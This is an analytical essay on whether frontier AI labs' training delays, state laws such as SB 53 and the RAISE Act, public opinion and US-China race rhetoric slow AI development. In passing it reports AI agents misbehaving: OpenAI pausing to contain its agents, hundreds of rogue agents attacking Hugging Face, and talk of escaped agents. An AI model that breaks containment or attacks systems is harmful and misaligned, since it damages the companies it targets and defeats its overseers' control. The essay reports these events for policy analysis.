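AI progress has not slowed on the available measures. The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), according to Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 points a year Epoch gives for the period since September 2024.

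METR's researchers found a bigger change inside Anthropic, where they worked from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They thought about 80% of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research. The estimate is rough because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR found staff's accounts very hard to interpret.

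If Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in 2025, the speed-up outweighs the delay. A year's worth of progress at the 2025 rate would take six months, or seven and a half with a six-week delay. At METR's lowest estimate of the speed-up, it would take about ten and a half months, including the delay. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise in full and still move faster than it did in 2025.

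The delays may still have had an effect, because the labs might have moved even faster without them. The index is also too coarse to show delays this short. The best score rises by 15 points a year, so stopping all progress for six weeks would lower it by less than two points, and OpenAI's two pauses together would lower it by about one. The main delays also came too late to appear in this evidence. METR finished its work before the essay of 30 November, and a training run that starts in January instead of November will affect the scores only when the finished model appears, probably well into 2027.

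A better test would need someone outside the lab to record the planned dates before any delay. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could note when each large training run was due to start, when it started, and how much computing power the lab used for other research in between. If a lab postponed a run but used just as much computing power on capabilities research, the delay would look more like a change of plan than a slowdown.

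### What rivals did with the time

Even short pauses might slow the whole field if they spread from lab to lab. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the same summer, but each was responding to its own accidents. Anthropic then disclosed its delay in pretraining less than a month after OpenAI restarted. OpenAI's example may have made that decision easier, much as players in the race experiment tended to copy their opponents. However, OpenAI said it paused to contain its agents, while Anthropic said its delay was mainly to prevent theft.

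Zuckerberg, who opposes a coordinated slowdown, said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited the delay to argue that companies can be careful without an agreement. The delay counts against the idea that only labs run by people worried about AI risk postpone releases.

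Google does not seem to have delayed its releases. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI cut the price of its best model for developers by 20% when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's delay therefore gave its rivals a chance to win its customers, and they were releasing new models anyway. No public figures yet show whether customers left Anthropic because of the delay.

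The blogger Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, those two could slow the field considerably by stopping together, even if Google and Meta kept going. Google's autumn releases make this less certain than it looked in September.

AI labs might not be allowed to stop together. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, and Amodei called coordination between labs "legally challenging" in his September essay. He wants the US government to grant an exemption so that labs can discuss coordinating. Until it does, a lab that wants the others to slow down can pause first and hope they follow, or ask Congress to require them to slow down.

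## Whether public pressure slows the labs, entrenches them or feeds the race with China

Congress is more likely to order a slowdown if voters want one. Polls suggest that most Americans do, but provide little evidence of how much people would give up for it.

### What voters say

In April and May 2025 Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded. When asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. The question didn't mention a catastrophe, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly about the security of their personal data.

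The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, asked about it more directly. In its survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. A campaign group chose the wording, and "proven safe" is easy to agree with when the question doesn't mention the downsides of waiting. But Gallup's question mentioned slower development, and support for rules was even higher.

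Neither poll shows that people would base their vote on the issue. Gallup also asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in 2025 hardly anyone named technology. Both polls came before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so AI has probably become a higher priority since. The size of that change matters because a politician can safely ignore an opinion that 80% of people hold if almost none of them vote on it.

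Most people in Gallup's AI survey also thought it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Political candidates can therefore claim majority support whether they promise safety rules or promise to beat China.

### How messages about a race change opinion

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested such messages in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published in January 2019. All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. In one, a security official wanted the country to invest heavily to stay ahead. In another, Elon Musk warned about the dangers of an arms race, and in the third, Stephen Hawking appealed to common humanity.

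Respondents then rated two statements, one calling for more investment in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and one calling for cooperation with China to avoid a dangerous race. On average they weakly agreed with both. Of those who favoured cooperation, 29% also favoured more military investment. The article quoting Musk reduced support for military investment by about a quarter, and the other two articles had little effect on it. The official's article may have had little effect because respondents had already read in the introduction that a race was under way.

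This is mild evidence against the backfire view, at least among ordinary people, since a warning made them less keen on racing. But that warning was about racing itself, and a warning that AI could overpower its makers might have a different effect. The same article might also have a different effect today, after years of news about Chinese models.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three newer experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI destroying humanity made readers more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the criticism that such warnings distract from present harms. Neither set of experiments tested whether fear of AI itself makes people more willing to race China, the effect most important to the backfire view.

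### What three state laws require

Public concern has produced state laws, though weaker ones than campaigners wanted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that even SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's RAISE Act also began with a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but lost it in negotiations with the governor.

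Illinois followed in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states' laws are so similar that they amount to a national standard, because labs will offer their models in all three.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
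| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can the state block a release? | No | No | No |

All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of their duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a report on each new model and a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. California also requires them to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the public can't see them.

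None of the laws is publicly known to have delayed or changed a release. Only California's has been in force long enough to do so, and a company can comply with it by publishing the right documents on launch day. A $1 million fine is also small for a company like Anthropic, which took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The law can still hold a company to its promises. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to follow its published framework and forbids misleading statements about doing so. But the developer writes the framework, and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise the company to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes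 this as a sign that a lab will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

California's law also didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. To count as a critical safety incident, an event must involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. Hundreds of agents can therefore attack another company without the developer having to report it to the state. Scott Wiener, the senator behind both California bills, considers the omission a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

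Lawmakers have responded to some of these gaps. In September California set standards for independent AI auditors and created a register of them (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). In November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and powers to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Public concern is slowly making the rules stricter, but none of these steps has yet given a state official the power to stop a model.

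### Officials and neighbours who did stop something

The federal government has interfered with releases more than any state has, and did so without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, citing national security. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) say in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

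It's unclear how much voters influenced this. The administration acted after Mythos had shown what such models could do to computer security, so officials may have been reacting to the technology rather than the public. Still, the episode shows that a government committed to winning a race will restrict its own labs when it sees an immediate threat.

Local opposition to data centres may have cost the industry more. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $98 billion worth of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Most opponents complained about electricity bills, water and noise, though Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sees the hostility largely as an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. If a shortage of data centres ever slows frontier training, people who have never thought about superintelligence will be partly responsible.

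### Rules that only giants can afford

Some opponents of regulation think public fear will help the biggest labs. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He thought frightened governments would outlaw openly shared models and leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta was giving its models away at the time, so it had a lot to lose from such a law.

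Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In a July 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he pointed out that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as a computer maker can't guarantee that for a laptop. A law demanding such a guarantee would in effect ban people from sharing models. Staff at a few large companies would then have the full power of the technology, while everyone else used limited products. Howard preferred regulating harmful uses.

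Part of what Howard feared has happened without any such law, as the restrictions on Mythos show. But anyone can still download models a few months behind the frontier, and no American law prevents it.

David Sacks has made the regulatory capture argument most forcefully in Washington. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a body that would test models before release, comparing it to queuing at the Department of Motor Vehicles, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He predicted that China would win and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture". These predictions are in tension, because the big labs would be unlikely to want a rule that badly slowed them unless it slowed their smaller competitors even more.

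Regulation could entrench the largest labs if compliance had a high fixed cost. Suppose it cost every company $10 million a year. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance, while Anthropic, at its third-quarter revenue rate, would spend about 0.015%. Sacks, quoted by Ya Libnan, called the requirements in Amodei's latest plan "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He said they wouldn't work for the many small, customised models that businesses now use.

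The state laws mostly avoid this problem. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has only light duties, even if it trains a model above the computing threshold. It must publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and not mislead people about catastrophic risk. The definition of a developer in California's SB 53 also covers only someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so a small firm that adapts someone else's large model for a customer seems to be exempt. One stated aim of the law is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

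According to Lawfare, startups dispute that these revenue limits free them from higher compliance costs. They could be right if, for instance, customers start asking every supplier for the documents that the law requires only of the largest. A startup would also lose its exemption if a big company bought it, because California counts the revenue of the whole group.

Sacks has a stronger case about the bill Anthropic wrote. In an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected that the bill set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts today's leading models at around 10²⁷, a hundred times higher.

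A rough calculation suggests how small a company that threshold could cover. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for about $2 an hour. At that price, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, 10²⁶ cost $140 million and 10²⁷ cost $1.4 billion. Many startups can raise $14 million, and the cost of computing keeps falling.

But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, would apply the rules only to companies that cross the compute threshold and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. If the bill keeps that condition, a startup could cross the compute threshold without facing the rules. Sacks would be right if Congress dropped the condition, or if inflation and growth eventually carried many ordinary software companies past $500 million.

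The biggest companies' behaviour also doesn't fit a simple account of regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, though it would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for amendments and then gave the bill lukewarm support. If large labs generally expected such laws to protect them from competition, more of them should have welcomed the bill. Newsom vetoed it because, he said, it covered only the largest models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous, which is almost the reverse of Sacks's complaint.

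### Amodei's five proposals

Existing laws are too light to entrench any company, but Amodei's proposals of 30 November would require much more. He wants companies to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and evaluators with employee-level access would work inside the labs. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. The government could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match.

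Some of these rules, such as a waiting period, would most hurt the lab with the best model. The limit on capabilities would also affect that lab first, but testing and embedded evaluators are more like the fixed costs that Sacks describes.

Amodei also takes two positions that could each cost Anthropic a lot of money, and that a company seeking protection would probably avoid. He thinks states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. In the passages thezvi quotes, he says federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling". He also thinks complying with the new rules shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits.

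He wants the government to crack down on distillation, which lets cheaper competitors imitate a leading model. This part of his plan has attracted less attention, but it is the most likely to entrench the labs. A crackdown might keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, but it would also protect the largest labs' prices from the companies that Sacks says he wants to defend.

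Amodei has changed his mind about how much law is needed. He wrote in June that the risks in 2023 and 2024 were still too vague to regulate well, and that early rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed the three states' disclosure laws. By this summer he wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft. His critics can reasonably reply that the company backed only weak laws until it was large enough to afford strong ones. But the models also became much more dangerous over the same period, which is what he had said would justify stronger laws.

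Few people outside Anthropic seem satisfied with Amodei's proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes safety experts who think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-assessment requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

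Other proposals leave more room for capture. Hassabis suggested a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. If the largest labs funded the body and supplied its experts, they would have many chances to shape its tests in their own favour. Sacks predicts the opposite, that the body would be self-regulatory in name only and would in fact be a government regulator. Whether the labs or the government controlled it would depend on who appointed its board.

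### China as an answer to regulation

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. Such talk could make careful development look like weakness, hinder cooperation, and persuade the other side to start racing. They wanted researchers and governments to describe AI as a shared project with shared benefits.

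Their advice had little effect. By 2025 companies and officials were regularly citing China as a reason not to regulate. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". The paper quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's claim that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

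Abiri argues that supporters of deregulation base the bargain on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead will last, though he reports that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is that rules slow innovation, whereas he thinks clear rules often reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that going faster makes a country safer, even if it spreads dangerous abilities more widely.

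An official could draw the opposite lesson from Abiri's first point and conclude that, if the gap is only a few months, the country may have no time to spare for safety. Abiri answers that a lead which disappears within months wasn't worth much. That is convincing for ordinary commercial AI, but it won't persuade someone who expects a decisive breakthrough and thinks all that matters is being two months ahead at the right moment.

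AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that limits on American labs would be valuable despite the threat from China, but that international limits should replace them as soon as possible. Amodei would address that threat with export controls. The National reported that he asked Congress to pass three chip bills: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. This might win over legislators who worry mainly about China. But Congress could easily pass the chip bills and ignore his five safety proposals. His essay would then have intensified the rivalry without slowing any American lab.

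The industry has put money behind the argument about China. The political group Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It wants light national rules in place of stricter state ones. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group said laws like his threatened American competitiveness and national security. A year later Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's essay calling for limits on how far AI may get ahead of people.

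In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This was only about a fifth of what the group's opponents started with.

Federal politicians have cited the AI race as a reason to block state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the measure by 99 to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that described a race with adversaries for supremacy and required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

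So far this campaign has weakened state laws more than it has stopped them. New York and Illinois finished their laws after the executive order, and the Senate vote shows that pointing to China doesn't always win votes. Many senators objected to the moratorium for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as protecting children and preserving state powers.

### How Beijing replied

The Chinese government also reacts to American warnings about AI. After Amodei's first essay in September, it described the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance.

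Beijing had some reason to take the essay that way. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger for the United States and the world", and he wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. The response is therefore weak evidence of how China would answer a proposal that treated both countries alike, but it does suggest that mixing fear of the technology with fear of a rival makes an agreement harder to reach.

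Trump cited China in the same week for the opposite purpose, saying that the United States was leading and he wanted to keep it that way. Each government used the other as a reason to reject the slowdown.

Less than two weeks later, after Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the White House announced on 25 September that the two governments had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue simply an AI dialogue. Amodei welcomed the reporting channel in his second essay. The two countries had reached an earlier agreement on AI in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

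The hotline talks suggest that alarm about AI can do more than feed rivalry. An incident channel makes sense only if both governments think an AI accident could spread across borders, and two months of news about escaped agents had made that easier to believe. Modest steps like this might also eventually let each side check whether the other is racing. However, a hotline doesn't itself slow development, and as far as is publicly known the talks haven't produced a limit on what either country trains.

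### Whether alarm caused the talk of a race

Talk of an AI race began before most of the public alarm about AI. In July 2017 China published its plan to lead the world in AI, and that September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh were writing about race rhetoric nearly five years before ChatGPT was released, when few politicians had heard anyone warn that AI might cause human extinction.

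Technology companies have also cited competition with China to oppose rules unrelated to catastrophe. In April 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing on Facebook's handling of personal data. If a senator proposed breaking up the company, he planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies. OpenAI made a similar argument about copyright in a 2025 submission to the US government, warning that America would lose the AI race if Chinese companies could train on copyrighted works and American companies couldn't.

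The timing is also evidence against public alarm being the main cause of race rhetoric. That rhetoric was strongest in Washington in 2025, when Vance was mocking "hand-wringing" and the House was trying to block state AI laws. If fear of AI had been driving it, we would expect officials to have talked about the race most when they took that fear most seriously. Instead, in September 2026, when public alarm was much higher, the administration combined race rhetoric with a voluntary safety accord and the dialogue with China.

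Alarm has probably still made the rhetoric about China worse in two ways. It leads to more proposals to regulate, and every serious one gives opponents another occasion to mention China. People who warn about superintelligence have also made the race seem more worth winning. In 2018 an official could say that China might gain better surveillance and more efficient factories from AI, whereas Aschenbrenner's readers could imagine China overwhelming every other country at once.
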